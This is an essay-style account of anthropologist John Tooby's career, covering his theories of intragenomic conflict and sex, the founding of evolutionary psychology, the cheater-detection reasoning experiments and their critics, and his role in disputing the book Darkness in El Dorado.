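# John Tooby: career, work and public views of a founder of evolutionary psychology

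## Education and early theory, to 1990

John Tooby (1952–2023) was an American anthropologist who, with his wife, the psychologist Leda Cosmides, founded evolutionary psychology, the study of the mind as a set of information-processing programs built by natural selection. They did nearly all of their important work together. *Evolutionary Psychology* (Cosmides and Tooby, 1993), a primer that grew out of their lecture notes, describes the field as a way of thinking that a psychologist can bring to any topic, rather than a topic like vision or memory.

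Tooby's career matters partly because his work was widely cited and reached many fields. UC Santa Barbara (2023), where he taught from 1990, reported 63,859 citations when it announced his death and listed fields the work had touched, from political science to philosophy. His career also matters because he attacked the standard assumption in the social sciences that the mind is a general-purpose learner and culture supplies most of its contents. Much of the case against that assumption dates from before 1990, and a surprising amount of it comes from genetics.

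The vocabulary is biological. Natural selection happens wherever organisms reproduce, offspring inherit their parents' design, designs vary, and some variants lead to more offspring than others. The more successful variants become more common, usually until the whole species has them. An adaptation is a feature that natural selection built because it helped ancestors reproduce. Bones are rigid because rigidity helped ancestors reproduce, but their whiteness is a by-product. An adaptive problem is a recurring condition in ancestral life whose solution affected reproduction, such as avoiding incest or spotting cheats. An evolved program is a mental mechanism that selection shaped to solve such a problem. Researchers specify it much as a programmer would, by its inputs, rules and outputs.

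In *The Past Explains the Present* (1990), Tooby and Cosmides used the example of the cleaner fish *Labroides dimidiata*, which typically starts life female and turns male when it becomes the largest fish in its group. They argued that the adaptation is the rule (if largest, become male; otherwise stay female) and the organs it produces, rather than maleness or femaleness itself. Two fish can therefore look and behave quite differently while running the same program. Most of Tooby's later claims about humans take the same form.

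### From physics to Harvard

In *Falling Into Place*, an essay for the website Edge, Tooby (2012) recalls giving up physics to study human nature as the hardest choice of his early scientific life. In 1970, he writes, a non-ideological account of human nature seemed urgent because of the politics of the time, possible because of computers, and necessary because social scientists were hostile to evolutionary biology. The theory of natural selection finally persuaded him, because it starts from first principles and yields long chains of deductions. He wrote this four decades later, and his account may be tidier than the events were, but his early papers clearly show the same taste for deduction from first principles.

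Tooby also took from physics the question of how living things can contain so much improbable, functional order when physical systems drift toward disorder, because disordered arrangements vastly outnumber ordered ones. Such order can build up in a system that copies itself. Copying errors that damage its ability to replicate die out, and the rare errors that improve it spread. No other known natural process accumulates functional order, so in Tooby's view psychologists should look only to natural selection for the origin of any intricate and useful mechanism they find in the mind.

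Tooby's curriculum vitae, *John Tooby* (Center for Evolutionary Psychology, 2023), lists three Harvard degrees: an A.B. in experimental psychology (1975), an A.M. in behavioral biology (1981) and a Ph.D. in biological anthropology (1989). Cosmides moved in the opposite direction, from a first degree in biology to a doctorate in cognitive psychology. According to the center's *CEP Founders*, both became interested in rebuilding psychology along evolutionary lines as Harvard undergraduates, and they met, married and began working together at Harvard.

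Tooby's graduate advisor was the anthropologist Irven DeVore, whose Simian Seminar brought primatologists and social scientists together to discuss human evolution. Robert Kurzban recalls in *In memoriam John Tooby* that, years later, the seminar sounded to Tooby's own students like a kind of academic speakeasy for ideas too shocking to voice elsewhere.

### Conflict inside the genome, and the point of sex

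The first paper on Tooby's publication list was about genes rather than the mind. *Cytoplasmic Inheritance and Intragenomic Conflict* (Cosmides and Tooby, 1981) began from a fact that evolutionary theorists had mostly neglected. (A footnote says that the order of names implies no seniority.) Most of an animal's genes sit on chromosomes in the cell nucleus, and each parent contributes half of them. A few genes sit elsewhere in the cell, for instance in the mitochondria, which supply it with energy. These genes nearly always come from the mother alone, so sons almost never pass them on.

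If a mother can raise five sons and five daughters, she can pass on her nuclear genes through all ten, but her mitochondrial genes only through the daughters. A mitochondrial mutation that made all ten young female would double the number of offspring that could pass it on. The change would not help nuclear genes spread, and would hinder them once daughters became common, because each of the scarce sons would then father more offspring. Selection therefore favours different traits depending on which set of genes it acts on. Biologists had found a real case in plants that produce both pollen and seed, where genes outside the nucleus make the pollen sterile.

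Cosmides and Tooby generalised this. They coined the word "coreplicon" for a set of genes that would all reproduce most successfully with the same bodily traits, and they divided the genome into several such sets, including the sex chromosomes where these segregate separately. They expected the sharpest conflict over the mechanism that determines sex, because it decides which genes reproduce together.

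The biologist Egbert Leigh had compared the genome to a parliament, in which the majority of genes would suppress any faction that acted against the rest. Cosmides and Tooby replied that small factions can win and that exceptions were already on record. In fruit flies, for example, a single nuclear mutation turns females into sterile males, overriding many genes that normally work together. They also made a logical argument that seems hard to refute: on a trait like the sex ratio, no outcome would suit both sets of genes, so the interests of one set must give way. They explicitly left open how often this matters in nature.

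Tooby wrote about the evolution of sex in a solo paper of 1982, "Pathogens, Polymorphism, and the Evolution of Sex", and again in a dissertation titled "The Evolution of Sex and Its Sequelae". Sex is a puzzle because it seems like a worse way to reproduce than cloning. A clone inherits intact a set of genes that was good enough for its parent to survive, while sex breaks up that set and mixes it with another organism's.

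Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, summarise the 1982 argument that sexual reproduction is a defence against parasites. A disease-causing microbe may go through nearly a million generations within one host's lifetime, during which it can evolve to exploit that host's particular proteins. If the host clones itself, all its offspring have the same proteins, and the microbe is already adapted to them. Mating gives each offspring a new combination, so the microbe has to start adapting again.

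The theory also explains why a population contains so many versions of so many genes. Sex protects a population only if it is already varied, because shuffling identical genes would achieve nothing. Parasites help to keep it varied because they adapt to the most common proteins, which gives individuals with rare proteins an advantage. As rare versions spread, they lose that advantage, so many versions persist.

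Tooby was one of several people to reach this idea at about the same time. William Hamilton and John Jaenike had published related arguments before 1982, and the 1990 summary cites them. The theory predicts that long-lived clonal animals should hardly exist, which is roughly what biologists find. A rival theory, that clones accumulate harmful mutations, also predicts that clonal lineages will be rare. The prediction about protein variety is more distinctive. It also mattered more for Tooby's next work, because it gave a reason for people to differ genetically that had nothing to do with their minds.

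### A programme for psychology

In *The Emergence of Evolutionary Psychology* (1985), Tooby turned from writing about genes to writing about minds. He wrote the paper for the founding of the Santa Fe Institute, an interdisciplinary research centre in New Mexico. The institute's proceedings volume, *Emerging Syntheses in Science*, includes the agenda of an October 1984 workshop. Tooby had planned the paper as half of a joint piece with DeVore, and he thanked Cosmides for "deep and extensive participation".

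Tooby argued that two obstacles had kept evolution out of psychology and that both were now gone. Evolutionary theory had been too vague to predict anything about behaviour until Hamilton, George Williams and others in the 1960s worked out what selection on genes implies for kinship, aggression, mating and the like. Psychology had been just as vague about mechanisms until computer science gave it a language for describing exactly what a mental process does with information. Researchers could now use evolutionary theory to identify the problem a mechanism had to solve and cognitive psychology to describe how it solved it.

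Many people accepted this for other animals but made an exception for humans, arguing that culture and learning had freed us from instinct. Tooby answered that animals, including humans, learn by means of evolved mechanisms. Very few of the things an animal could do lead to survival and offspring, so an animal able to learn anything would mostly learn things that killed it. He argued that flexibility could have evolved only together with mechanisms to guide it, and that psychologists should look for those mechanisms.

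That argument seems to me not to rely on any particular experiment. This is a strength, but it also limits the argument to showing that some guidance must exist, without establishing how much.

 

Tooby turned to linguistics and artificial intelligence for evidence on how much knowledge the mind must start with. Noam Chomsky had argued that children hear too little speech to work out grammar by induction alone, so they must start with expectations about it. Programmers trying to make computers parse sentences or see had found that simple learning rules failed and that they had to supply large amounts of specific knowledge first. This was a fair reading of the field in 1985, but the argument is weaker now because language models learn grammar from text without a built-in grammar, though they need far more text than any child hears.

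The same paper contains an early version of the theory of emotion that Tooby and Cosmides developed later. When a hunter-gatherer sees a distant lion, the feeling of fear acts as an internal signal that changes how the other programs run. Hunger and thoughts about where to find food switch off, and hearing sharpens. Ambiguous shadows start to look like lions, which produces more false alarms, but a false alarm is less harmful than a missed lion. Attention fixes on the danger and on escape routes, while the body prepares to run or fight. On this account, fear is the whole coordinated state that the feeling sets off, and emotion is one of the ways thinking is organised rather than a rival to it.

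In a 1987 chapter on reconstructing the behaviour of early hominids, Tooby and DeVore used the idea of the "cognitive niche" to explain how minds full of evolved programs could produce so many ways of life in so many places. As Steven Pinker explains in his Nautilus obituary of Tooby, *Psychology Lost a Great Mind*, the human niche is an ability rather than a place or a food supply. People use knowledge, language and cooperation to outcompete other species in real time, while those species can respond only over evolutionary time. A group of people can devise a new trap or a way of cooking the poison out of a plant and teach it to their children, whereas an antelope's speed or a plant's poison takes many generations to improve. The variety of human ways of life is therefore what one would expect from a shared set of specialised abilities.

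### Stanford and the two papers of 1990

Tooby spent 1988–89 as a postdoctoral scholar at Stanford with Roger Shepard, a cognitive psychologist who had argued that evolution built the geometry of real motion into the way the mind represents moving objects. In 1989–90 he held a fellowship at the Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences, also at Stanford, where he and Cosmides formed a Special Project on Evolutionary Psychology with three other researchers. He took longer to find a permanent post. Kurzban, a loyal former student, mentions struggles on the job market and blames anthropologists' coolness toward biology, an explanation that is not implausible. In 1990 the couple moved to Santa Barbara, where they finished *The Adapted Mind* and later founded their research center.

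In "The Past Explains the Present", one of two long papers that came out that year, Tooby and Cosmides disagreed with fellow evolutionists, many of whom studied behaviour by asking whether it increases reproduction now. Austin Hughes had called appeals to past advantage a weak method, and Robin Dunbar had suggested that varied social behaviour might all express one deep rule, to rear as many offspring as possible. Tooby and Cosmides thought this confused the process of selection with its product. Selection favours whatever reproduces best, but that doesn't mean any animal has reproduction as a goal. In their view, an animal is an adaptation-executer, which runs programs that selection shaped in conditions that may no longer exist.

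Their main example was the Israeli kibbutz. Close relatives who have children together risk passing on two copies of a harmful gene, so avoiding incest was an adaptive problem. People cannot see genes, but among hunter-gatherers the children one grew up beside were usually kin. The evolved program appears to use that cue, reducing sexual interest according to the length of close contact during the first years of life. Kibbutzim raised unrelated children together in small groups from infancy, and those children showed little sexual interest in one another as adults. Tooby and Cosmides explained this as the program working normally in a setting where the cue no longer indicated kinship. Unlike an explanation based on present benefits, theirs did not have to show that avoiding these suitable partners increased reproduction.

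They applied the same reasoning to emotions. In their account, an emotion sorts a new situation into a type that recurred in ancestral life, such as facing a predator or a partner's infidelity, and puts the mind into the state that on average served ancestors well in such situations. How well that state works today depends on how closely present conditions resemble ancestral ones. They argued that even conscious planning relies on categories of ancestral origin.

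The anthropologist Paul Turke had questioned how anyone could know what ancestral conditions were, and objected to treating the past as uniform. Tooby and Cosmides replied that the "environment of evolutionary adaptedness", the standard term for those conditions, is a statistical composite of the features that affected reproduction while a given adaptation was evolving, rather than a particular place or period. It can therefore include any amount of variation, and it differs from one adaptation to another. They added that adaptations are themselves evidence of past conditions, as eyes show that there was light and immune systems show that there was disease.

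They admitted that this sounds circular, since they also wanted to use the past to discover adaptations. They compared the problem to solving simultaneous equations, arguing that enough independent findings, from many species and many adaptations, would make the unknowns solvable. I think that is right in principle, and there are plenty of findings about eyes and immune systems. But in 1990 there was much less evidence for a proposed program behind a social emotion, so circularity is a real risk in such cases.

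In their universality paper, Tooby and Cosmides addressed another objection, that people differ genetically in thousands of ways and so may not share one human nature. Their answer relied on sexual recombination, which shuffles parental genes in each generation. A complex adaptation, such as an eye or a program for social reasoning, needs many genes to build parts that fit together. Each child gets a random half of each parent's genes, so if the necessary genes varied from person to person, recombination would keep breaking up the set.

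A design that depends on many genes can be reliable only if nearly everyone carries nearly all of them. If a design needs 50 genes, each present in 90% of people and inherited independently, the chance that one person has them all is 0.9 multiplied by itself 50 times, or about 0.5%. If each gene is present in 99% of people, about 60% have the full set. At 99.9%, about 95% do. The exact figures mean little, because real genes aren't fully independent and a design may still work, though less well, with a part missing.

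Men and women confirm the argument even though they have different and complex reproductive organs, because both sexes carry almost all the genes for both designs. A genetic switch on the Y chromosome determines which design develops. In alligators, the temperature of the egg determines it. Tooby and Cosmides expected most alternative strategies in human psychology to depend on circumstances, as sex does in alligators, with everyone carrying all the options. They reasoned that a person who can respond to the situation will usually do better than one whose strategy is fixed at conception.

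Heritability measures how much of the variation in a trait comes from genetic differences, so a trait that everybody shares has none. The number of legs people are born with has a heritability of about zero, even though legs have a genetic basis. Tooby and Cosmides concluded that heritable differences in personality are mostly not adaptations. They attributed some to mutations and many to side effects of the protein variety that parasites maintain. They compared people to houses built on the same floor plan in wood, brick or stone, where the material would matter to termites but hardly to the occupants. One person may have a lower threshold for anger than another, even though both have the same program for anger.

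Hamilton had suggested in 1987 that selection might maintain heritable differences in psychology directly. Human social life offers many niches, and a temperament that is advantageous while rare will spread until it is common enough to lose its advantage, so several temperaments persist together. Tooby and Cosmides accepted that this could happen where one gene or a few genes were enough, or where many genes each made a small quantitative change to an existing mechanism. They ruled out the possibility that some people have genes for a whole alternative program that others lack. They argued that anyone who claims that extraversion and introversion, for example, are rival strategies must show that the component traits vary together, that the combination makes adaptive sense, and that each strategy becomes less successful as it becomes more common. They knew of no personality trait that had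 met all three conditions.

The concession is a large one, because most of the personality differences that psychologists measure are differences of degree, which recombination does not disrupt. The argument from recombination therefore strongly supports a shared architecture, but gives much weaker support to the claim that the heritable differences within it are mostly noise or a by-product of disease.

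## The Adapted Mind and the experiments on reasoning, from 1990

Tooby joined the anthropology department at Santa Barbara in 1990, where Donald Symons, who studied the evolution of human sexuality, already taught. Two years later Oxford University Press published *The Adapted Mind*, which Tooby and Cosmides edited with the anthropologist Jerome Barkow. The editors commissioned all the chapters, on subjects from mate preferences and pregnancy sickness to food sharing among primates. They wanted to present the new field to a wider scientific audience, as they explain in their introduction, *Evolutionary Psychology and Conceptual Integration* (Cosmides, Tooby and Barkow, 1992). Tooby and Cosmides also wrote the long opening chapter, in which they attack the prevailing theory of culture, and a chapter on experiments that Cosmides had begun as a graduate student.

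### The argument against a general-purpose mind

In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992), Tooby and Cosmides gave the name Standard Social Science Model to the view that the mind is a general-purpose learner filled by culture. They presented it as a chain of inferences, most of which sound like common sense. Babies are much the same everywhere, but adults differ greatly between societies. A constant cannot explain a variable, so human nature cannot explain these differences. Babies also lack the skills and beliefs of the adults around them, so children must get these from their group. The group's culture comes from earlier culture. Psychologists can then study only learning, which must work equally well on any content because children can absorb any culture.

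Tooby and Cosmides accepted the premise about babies and agreed that genes do not explain why societies differ, but they rejected the conclusion drawn from these points. They argued that a mental program could develop late without coming from culture, just as teeth and breasts are absent at birth and develop later without being learned.

The anthropologist Clifford Geertz, one of the chapter's main representatives of the Standard Social Science Model, had dismissed the blank slate as a straw man "which no one of any seriousness holds". Tooby and Cosmides replied that Geertz had merely replaced the slate with a general-purpose computer that gets all its programs from culture. They had a point, because Geertz had also written that even our emotions are cultural products. But they admitted that they had left out qualifications and whole schools of dissenters, and that no scholar was a pure example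 of the model.

Many critics have not accepted the description. The philosopher Robert Richardson called the choice between the two models a false dichotomy. The label fits a strong tendency in twentieth-century anthropology and behaviourist psychology but is too sweeping for the social sciences as a whole. Cosmides and Tooby nevertheless continued to call it the reigning orthodoxy in most of psychology in *The Modular Nature of Human Intelligence*.

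The case against a general-purpose learner starts from the number of things it might do. If a person can choose among only 100 acts each minute, there are 10,000 possible sequences after two minutes, a trillion after six, and 10<sup>120</sup> after an hour, which is vastly more than the atoms in the observable universe. This growth is called combinatorial explosion. Nearly all the sequences are useless or fatal, and no creature could compare them, so something must rule most of them out in advance. Chomsky described the same difficulty for learning in his argument about grammar.

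This shows that the mind needs guidance, as Tooby had already argued in 1985. The 1992 chapter adds reasons for that guidance to come from many domain-specific mechanisms, each an evolved program specialised for one kind of content. A method that has to work on every problem can rely only on what all problems have in common, but a frog's eye can have a simple bug detector because insects share features that objects in general do not.

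Success also means something different in each domain. Judging distance well and choosing a mate well have nothing in common except that both helped ancestors reproduce, and an individual cannot observe that effect when choosing. People also could not learn from experience to avoid childhood companions as mates, as in the kibbutz example, but that rule could evolve by selection over thousands of generations.

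Tooby and Cosmides added that a mind with specialised programs can still use any helpful general method, so it loses nothing by having the programs. They borrowed William James's idea that humans are more flexible than other animals because they have more instincts.

The argument is convincing against a learner with no built-in content, but less so as a case for hundreds of specialised programs. A fairly general learner need not compare every sequence of acts. It can copy other people, generalise from similar cases, and use a few built-in signals, such as pain and hunger, to tell success from failure. Tooby and Cosmides could correctly reply that these signals and the ability to recognise similar cases are themselves built-in content. The dispute would then be about how much content there is and how specialised it is, which only experiments can settle.

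The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro and the psychologist William Epstein similarly objected in 1998 that evolutionary reasoning does not force a domain-specific view, because one mechanism can do several jobs, just as one screwdriver can put a screw in or take it out. In *Evolutionizing the Cognitive Sciences* (1998), Tooby and Cosmides replied that somebody has to decide which way to turn the screwdriver, and that the machinery for deciding must distinguish the two tasks. They added that they had always regarded evolutionary theory as a guide to experiments, never a substitute for them.

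Their answer about the screwdriver is good, but they defended a milder position than the one in the book. In 1992 they had written that the mind needs at least as many domain-specific adaptations as there are recurring tasks with different criteria for success. In 1998 they expected many more mechanisms to have some domain-specific features alongside general ones, and mentioned a fairly general mechanism for judging frequencies that they had proposed themselves. They also called attempts to learn syntax with general-purpose neural networks "quite sharp failures", a judgment that language models have since shown to be wrong.

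A mind made of specialised programs must also handle problems that no ancestor faced. In *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence*, Cosmides and Tooby distinguished dedicated from improvisational intelligence. Dedicated intelligence, such as a bat's sonar, solves a fixed set of problems, while improvisational intelligence exploits new or temporary circumstances. They suggested that people improvise by combining many dedicated programs, with further machinery to track where each piece of information applies. They called the evolution of this ability a profound puzzle, so they did not regard specialisation as a complete theory of human thought.

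### Explaining culture

Tooby and Cosmides called their alternative the Integrated Causal Model. In this model, evolved programs interact with the environment to produce culture and behaviour, so anthropologists need psychology to explain culture.

Tooby and Cosmides illustrated their earlier point that people are adaptation-executers with the example of a woman called Susan who salts her eggs. They thought it a mistake to ask how the salt increases her reproduction rather than what taste for salt she inherited and how that taste matched the body's needs and the supply of salt in the ancestral past. If salt was often scarce, a strong liking for it would have helped people, and the same liking can lead them to eat too much when salt is easy to get.

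To show how a universal mind could produce different cultures by responding to circumstances, they imagined aliens replacing everyone on Earth with identical jukeboxes. Each jukebox holds thousands of songs and chooses one according to its location and the date, so all the jukeboxes in Rio play one song while all those in Beijing play another. A jukebox that moves from one city to the other switches to the local song. An observer would see what looks like two cultures, even though no jukebox has learned anything from another.

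Tooby and Cosmides called this pattern evoked culture. They suggested, for instance, that ecological conditions might evoke different attitudes to sharing food among hunter-gatherers. They used "metaculture" for what people everywhere have in common, such as grief at a loss or anger at a deliberate injury. They attributed metaculture to a shared human mind and the many features of the world that people also share.

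Tooby and Cosmides accepted that people also learn from one another. A child observes only what others do and say, and has to work out the ideas behind it. Specialised mental programs make some ideas easier to reconstruct than others, and the easier ones spread. They called the result epidemiological culture, drawing on the French anthropologist Dan Sperber, who had compared the spread of ideas to the spread of disease. The different processes can also work together. A drought might evoke new attitudes in everyone, which would make some old ideas unattractive and help some new ones spread.

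The jukebox example shows that people in one place can share behaviour they did not learn, but not how often this happens. Tooby and Cosmides acknowledged that the example was an extreme case. To show that a particular custom is evoked, researchers would have to find that the same conditions produce it in groups that have had no contact.

### Detecting cheats

In *Cognitive Adaptations for Social Exchange* (1992), Cosmides and Tooby used reasoning as their main test case because it seemed the least likely place to find specialised programs. Even the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who had argued for specialised mechanisms in perception and language, regarded reasoning as general-purpose.

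Cosmides and Tooby concentrated on social exchange, a form of cooperation in which one party provides a benefit on condition that the other meets a requirement. Game theorists had shown that a tendency to help non-relatives cannot spread if others keep taking the help and giving nothing back. Cosmides and Tooby inferred that people should have a mental program for detecting cheats, people who take the benefit without meeting the requirement.

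The experiments used the Wason selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1966. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the rule is "If a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other." Participants must say which cards they need to turn over to see whether any of them breaks the rule.

The answer is D and 7, because the D might have a wrong number on its back and the 7 might have a D. The 3 cannot break the rule, because the rule does not say what must be on the back of a 3. Fewer than 25% of people usually get this right. Most choose D alone, or D and 3. Familiar subject matter helps only a little, and not reliably. More than half of people typically still fail when the rule is one such as "If a person goes to Boston, he takes the subway."

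Cosmides then gave Harvard students a rule from an invented culture: if a man eats cassava root, he must have a tattooed face. In one version of the story, cassava root is a prized aphrodisiac, the alternative food is a bitter nut, and a tattoo means a man is married. The people disapprove of sex outside marriage and reserve cassava for married men. The cards describe four men, one eating cassava, one eating nuts, one with a tattoo and one without. The correct cards to check are the man eating cassava and the man without a tattoo.

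About 75% of the students chose those two cards. In another version, both foods were ordinary, and married men lived where cassava grew. When the story made a rule merely descriptive, as here, only 21% to 25% of students chose the right cards. Cassava and tattoos were equally strange in both versions, so familiarity could not explain the difference.

The students might still have been using ordinary logic, which the story made easier to apply. Cosmides tested this by switching the two halves of the rule to give "If a man has a tattoo on his face, then he eats cassava root." A cheat is still an unmarried man who eats cassava, but a man now breaks the literal rule by having a tattoo and not eating cassava.

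| Card | Original rule | Switched rule |
|---|---|---|
| Eats cassava | Cheat check and logic | Cheat check |
| Eats nuts | Neither | Logic |
| Tattoo | Neither | Logic |
| No tattoo | Cheat check and logic | Cheat check |

In two experiments with 24 students each, 67% and 75% chose the cards that would expose a cheat. Only one of the 48 gave the logical answer. This is probably the most striking result in the series, because most students gave an illogical answer that almost nobody gives to other versions of the task.

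The psychologists Ken Manktelow and David Over had pointed out, however, that people may have understood the switched rule as "If a man has a tattoo, he *may* eat cassava". Cosmides and Tooby answered that their theory predicts this reading, and that a logician would turn over no cards, because in strict logic nothing could violate a rule about what is merely possible. This refutes the idea that people apply textbook logic to the sentence, but they may still first work out who has permission to do what, and then reason about this in some general way.

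Gigerenzer and Hug showed that people's answers also depend on whose side they take. They used the rule that an employee who gets a pension must have worked for the firm for at least ten years. People who imagined being the employer looked for employees who got a pension without working long enough. Those who imagined being an employee looked for people who had worked ten years but got no pension, although the rule as written does not promise them one.

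Cosmides and Tooby also tested whether people reason well about deals just because deals are easy to think about. They gave 75 Stanford students similar stories and asked them to look for altruists, people who meet the requirement and do not take the benefit. They had no reason from evolutionary theory to expect a mental program for this. Only 8% to 28% of the students chose the right cards, depending on the story. In case the word "altruistically" was the problem, they gave another 75 students versions with "selflessly" instead, and 12% to 40% succeeded. The average for comparable problems about cheats was 74%. Understanding the deal is therefore not enough, although looking for unrewarded generosity is also less familiar than looking for cheats.

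### The Shiwiar and a patient with brain damage

All of these participants lived in industrial societies, where they might have learned to watch for cheats through school and commerce. In *Cross-cultural evidence of cognitive adaptations for social exchange among the Shiwiar*, Sugiyama, Tooby and Cosmides (2002) gave the task to Shiwiar people in the Ecuadorian Amazon, who live by hunting and gardening. The researchers chose the Shiwiar because their way of life was about as different from that of industrial societies as any that still existed.

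The Shiwiar picked the cards that could reveal a cheat about as often as Harvard students did, though they were more likely to turn over irrelevant cards too. The result makes it unlikely that schooling or a market economy creates the skill of detecting cheats.

In the same year, Valerie Stone and colleagues, including Cosmides and Tooby, reported on a patient, R.M., who had damage to parts of the brain involved in emotion and social judgement. They tested R.M. on rules about social exchange and rules about precautions, such as wearing a mask when working with infectious patients. Both kinds have the form "If you do this, you must do that", and people without brain damage find them about equally easy. R.M. solved 70% of the precaution problems, a normal score, but only 39% of the exchange problems. Two other patients with partly overlapping damage did not show this gap.

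The Center for Evolutionary Psychology argues that damage to a general reasoning system should have lowered both scores. R.M.'s results are stronger evidence than the comparison between cassava and letters, because the two sets of problems were so alike. But R.M. is a single patient, and nobody in the study showed the opposite pattern, with good scores on exchange and poor ones on precautions. Exchange problems might therefore depend more on some broader social ability that R.M. had lost, such as imagining what other people want.

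### Disputes over the card task

The best-known objection to the experiments came from Sperber, who also believed that the mind contains many specialised mechanisms. In 1995 he, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto explained the results using relevance theory, an account of how people understand what others say. On this view, people draw the consequences of a rule that come most easily to mind and turn over the cards that bear on them. "If D, then 3" brings to mind Ds and 3s, so people choose those. A story about a forbidden treat brings to mind a man who eats it without permission, so people choose the cards that would expose him. Sperber and his colleagues used this account to write problems that did not involve exchange but that most people could solve.

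Sperber and Girotto later argued, in *Does the selection task detect cheater-detection?*, that evolutionary psychologists had relied so heavily on the four-card selection task that "the hypothesis has in fact not yet been tested".

Laurence Fiddick, Cosmides and Tooby had replied to the 1995 paper in 2000. They wanted to explain why people so readily think of a cheat when they read about a deal, and argued that relevance theory takes this for granted. They also removed the if-then rule from some problems and had two parties state only what each wanted from the other. People still looked for the cheat, which is hard to explain if success depends on how they interpret a conditional sentence. However, Sperber's problems show that good performance alone is not a sign of a cheat-detection program.

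Fodor objected in 2000 that the two kinds of rule pose different problems. "If D, then 3" is a statement that may be true or false, while the cassava rule gives men who eat cassava a duty to have a tattoo. The card showing a man with no tattoo directly contradicts that duty, so Fodor argued that people notice it without any special program. Cosmides and Tooby answered in 2008 that people should then do well on any rule that imposes a duty. But performance drops when breaking such a rule would bring no benefit or would be an innocent mistake. R.M.'s results also count against Fodor's explanation, because precaution rules impose duties too.

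In his book *Adapting Minds* (2005), a critique of evolutionary psychology, the philosopher David Buller also argued that the experiments compare rules about duties with rules that describe. Cosmides, Tooby and two colleagues replied that year by citing the evidence from other rules about duties, which seems to answer this part of the critique.

Buller also objected that experience can shape brain circuits for particular jobs during a person's life, much as the immune system produces antibodies in response to infections. An adult could then have a specialised ability to detect cheats, and could lose it through brain damage, without having inherited a program for it. The card experiments cannot rule this out. The Shiwiar study rules out experiences found only in industrial societies as the cause, but children everywhere take part in exchanges and sometimes get cheated.

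## The Center, the Society and later research, 1994–2023

The card experiments had tested only one of the many programs that Tooby and Cosmides expected to find. To look for others, they founded the Center for Evolutionary Psychology at Santa Barbara in 1994, and Tooby co-directed it for the rest of his life. The center credits Donald Symons, more than anyone else, with bringing it to the university. Its researchers follow the method Tooby outlined in 1985, looking for evolved programs through experiments and studies of the brain, and they also study how these programs shape culture.

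A mental program that is part of human nature should appear in all populations, so the center could not rely on American students alone. Tooby directed its field station in the Ecuadorian Amazon, according to Edge's *John Tooby (1952-2023)*, and its members ran parallel experiments in countries from Argentina to Japan.

The grants for this work grew over time, according to Tooby's curriculum vitae. Two grants, from the National Science Foundation and the James S. McDonnell Foundation, totaled $500,000 for 1991–1996. In 2004 Tooby was one of 21 finalists from more than 1,300 nominees for a Pioneer Award from the National Institutes of Health, but he did not win. Cosmides won one the next year with a proposal they had written together. The award provided $2.5 million for their joint research, with Tooby as co-investigator. The John Templeton Foundation later gave almost $2.6 million for work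 on cooperation and on how people value one another.

Tooby, usually with Cosmides or other colleagues, trained 24 people who completed doctorates. Among them, Robert Kurzban went to the University of Pennsylvania, Clark Barrett to UCLA, Debra Lieberman to the University of Miami, Aaron Sell to Heidelberg University in Ohio and Daniel Sznycer to Oklahoma State. Steven Pinker wrote *How the Mind Works* during a year as a fellow of the center, and the anthropologist Pascal Boyer worked there on *Religion Explained*.

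Lab meetings were very long, and there was always pizza. Tooby told Kurzban to read the methods and results of a paper before its introduction, so that he could decide what the data showed before the authors told him. He also asked Kurzban for the most common number of citations for a scientific paper, which was zero, and advised him not to write papers that go uncited.

### The charges against Chagnon and Neel

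The Human Behavior and Evolution Society, the main society for evolutionary research on human behaviour, elected Tooby president for 1999–2001. In September 2000 he received a copy of a letter in which two anthropologists, Terence Turner and Leslie Sponsel, warned the American Anthropological Association about a forthcoming book, *Darkness in El Dorado*, by the journalist Patrick Tierney.

The book attacked Napoleon Chagnon and the late geneticist James Neel, who had worked among the Yanomamö, an indigenous people of Venezuela and Brazil. Turner and Sponsel wrote that Neel had probably caused a deadly measles epidemic on purpose in 1968, by using a dangerous vaccine, to test a eugenic theory. They relayed claims that Chagnon had helped him, manipulated data and started wars.

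Chagnon was a prominent member of the society, so Tooby had to look into the charges. Tooby was hardly neutral. In *Jungle Fever*, an article for the online magazine Slate, he told readers that Chagnon was a friend and a colleague in the same department (Tooby, 2000). The two men had also supervised doctoral students together.

Tooby began with the vaccine, Edmonston B, which contained a weakened live virus. He telephoned the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and learned that researchers had looked hard for cases of a live measles vaccine spreading from one person to another, but had documented none in hundreds of millions of uses. If the vaccine did not spread, it could not have started an epidemic. Neel said that he had heard of an outbreak and begun vaccinating people to stop it. Turner later conceded that a medical expert he had consulted had refuted Tierney's medical claims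 "point by point".

Hagen, Price and Tooby (2001), in *Preliminary report*, then compared the book with its sources at length. Edward Hagen and Michael Price had both trained at the center, and the three stated that they were not speaking for the university. One of their examples concerns G. S. Wilson, a British public health official who spoke at a 1961 conference on measles vaccination. Tierney presented Wilson as warning that the Edmonston vaccine might kill. But Wilson was talking about vaccines in general, and he added that the case for measles vaccination was much stronger in the tropics, where the disease killed more people. Hagen and colleagues concluded that the book appeared to be deliberately fraudulent.

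Tierney replied in *Response to John Tooby* (W. W. Norton, 2000) that he had never accused Neel of intending an epidemic and did not claim to know how it began. This is true of the published book, but Tooby had read the galley proofs. According to the American Anthropological Association's *Preliminary Report*, these contained the claim that Neel started the epidemic to test a theory. Tierney also denied Tooby's suggestion that he had depended on the Salesians, missionaries who were feuding with Chagnon, and said that an unaffiliated Protestant mission had provided his transport.

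The historian Alice Dreger later spent a year investigating the affair and conducted about 40 interviews. In *Darkness's Descent on the American Anthropological Association* (2011), she found that Neel had taken expert advice on which vaccine to use and that measles had broken out before his team arrived. She also obtained an earlier, unpublished book in which Tierney described how Catholic priests of another order had housed and protected him in the Amazon. Tooby's guess about missionary help was therefore partly right, but his argument about the vaccine was much stronger because it relied on evidence that anyone could check.

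The American Anthropological Association set up a task force in 2001 and accepted its report in May 2002. In its announcement, the association said the book contained "numerous unfounded, misrepresented, and sensationalistic accusations". The task force dismissed the charges against Neel but faulted Chagnon, partly for depicting the Yanomamö in a way that harmed them.

In 2005 the members voted 846 to 338 to rescind the acceptance. In their resolution, which the association published in *AAA Rescinds Acceptance of the El Dorado Report*, they objected that the association had broken its own rule against judging ethics complaints, and that the task force had denied the accused a fair process and had conflicts of interest. Only about 11% of eligible members voted. The resolution explicitly took no position on whether the charges were true, so the vote did not clear Chagnon. Stronger support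 for him and Neel comes from other bodies, including the National Academy of Sciences, which examined some of the charges and found them without merit.

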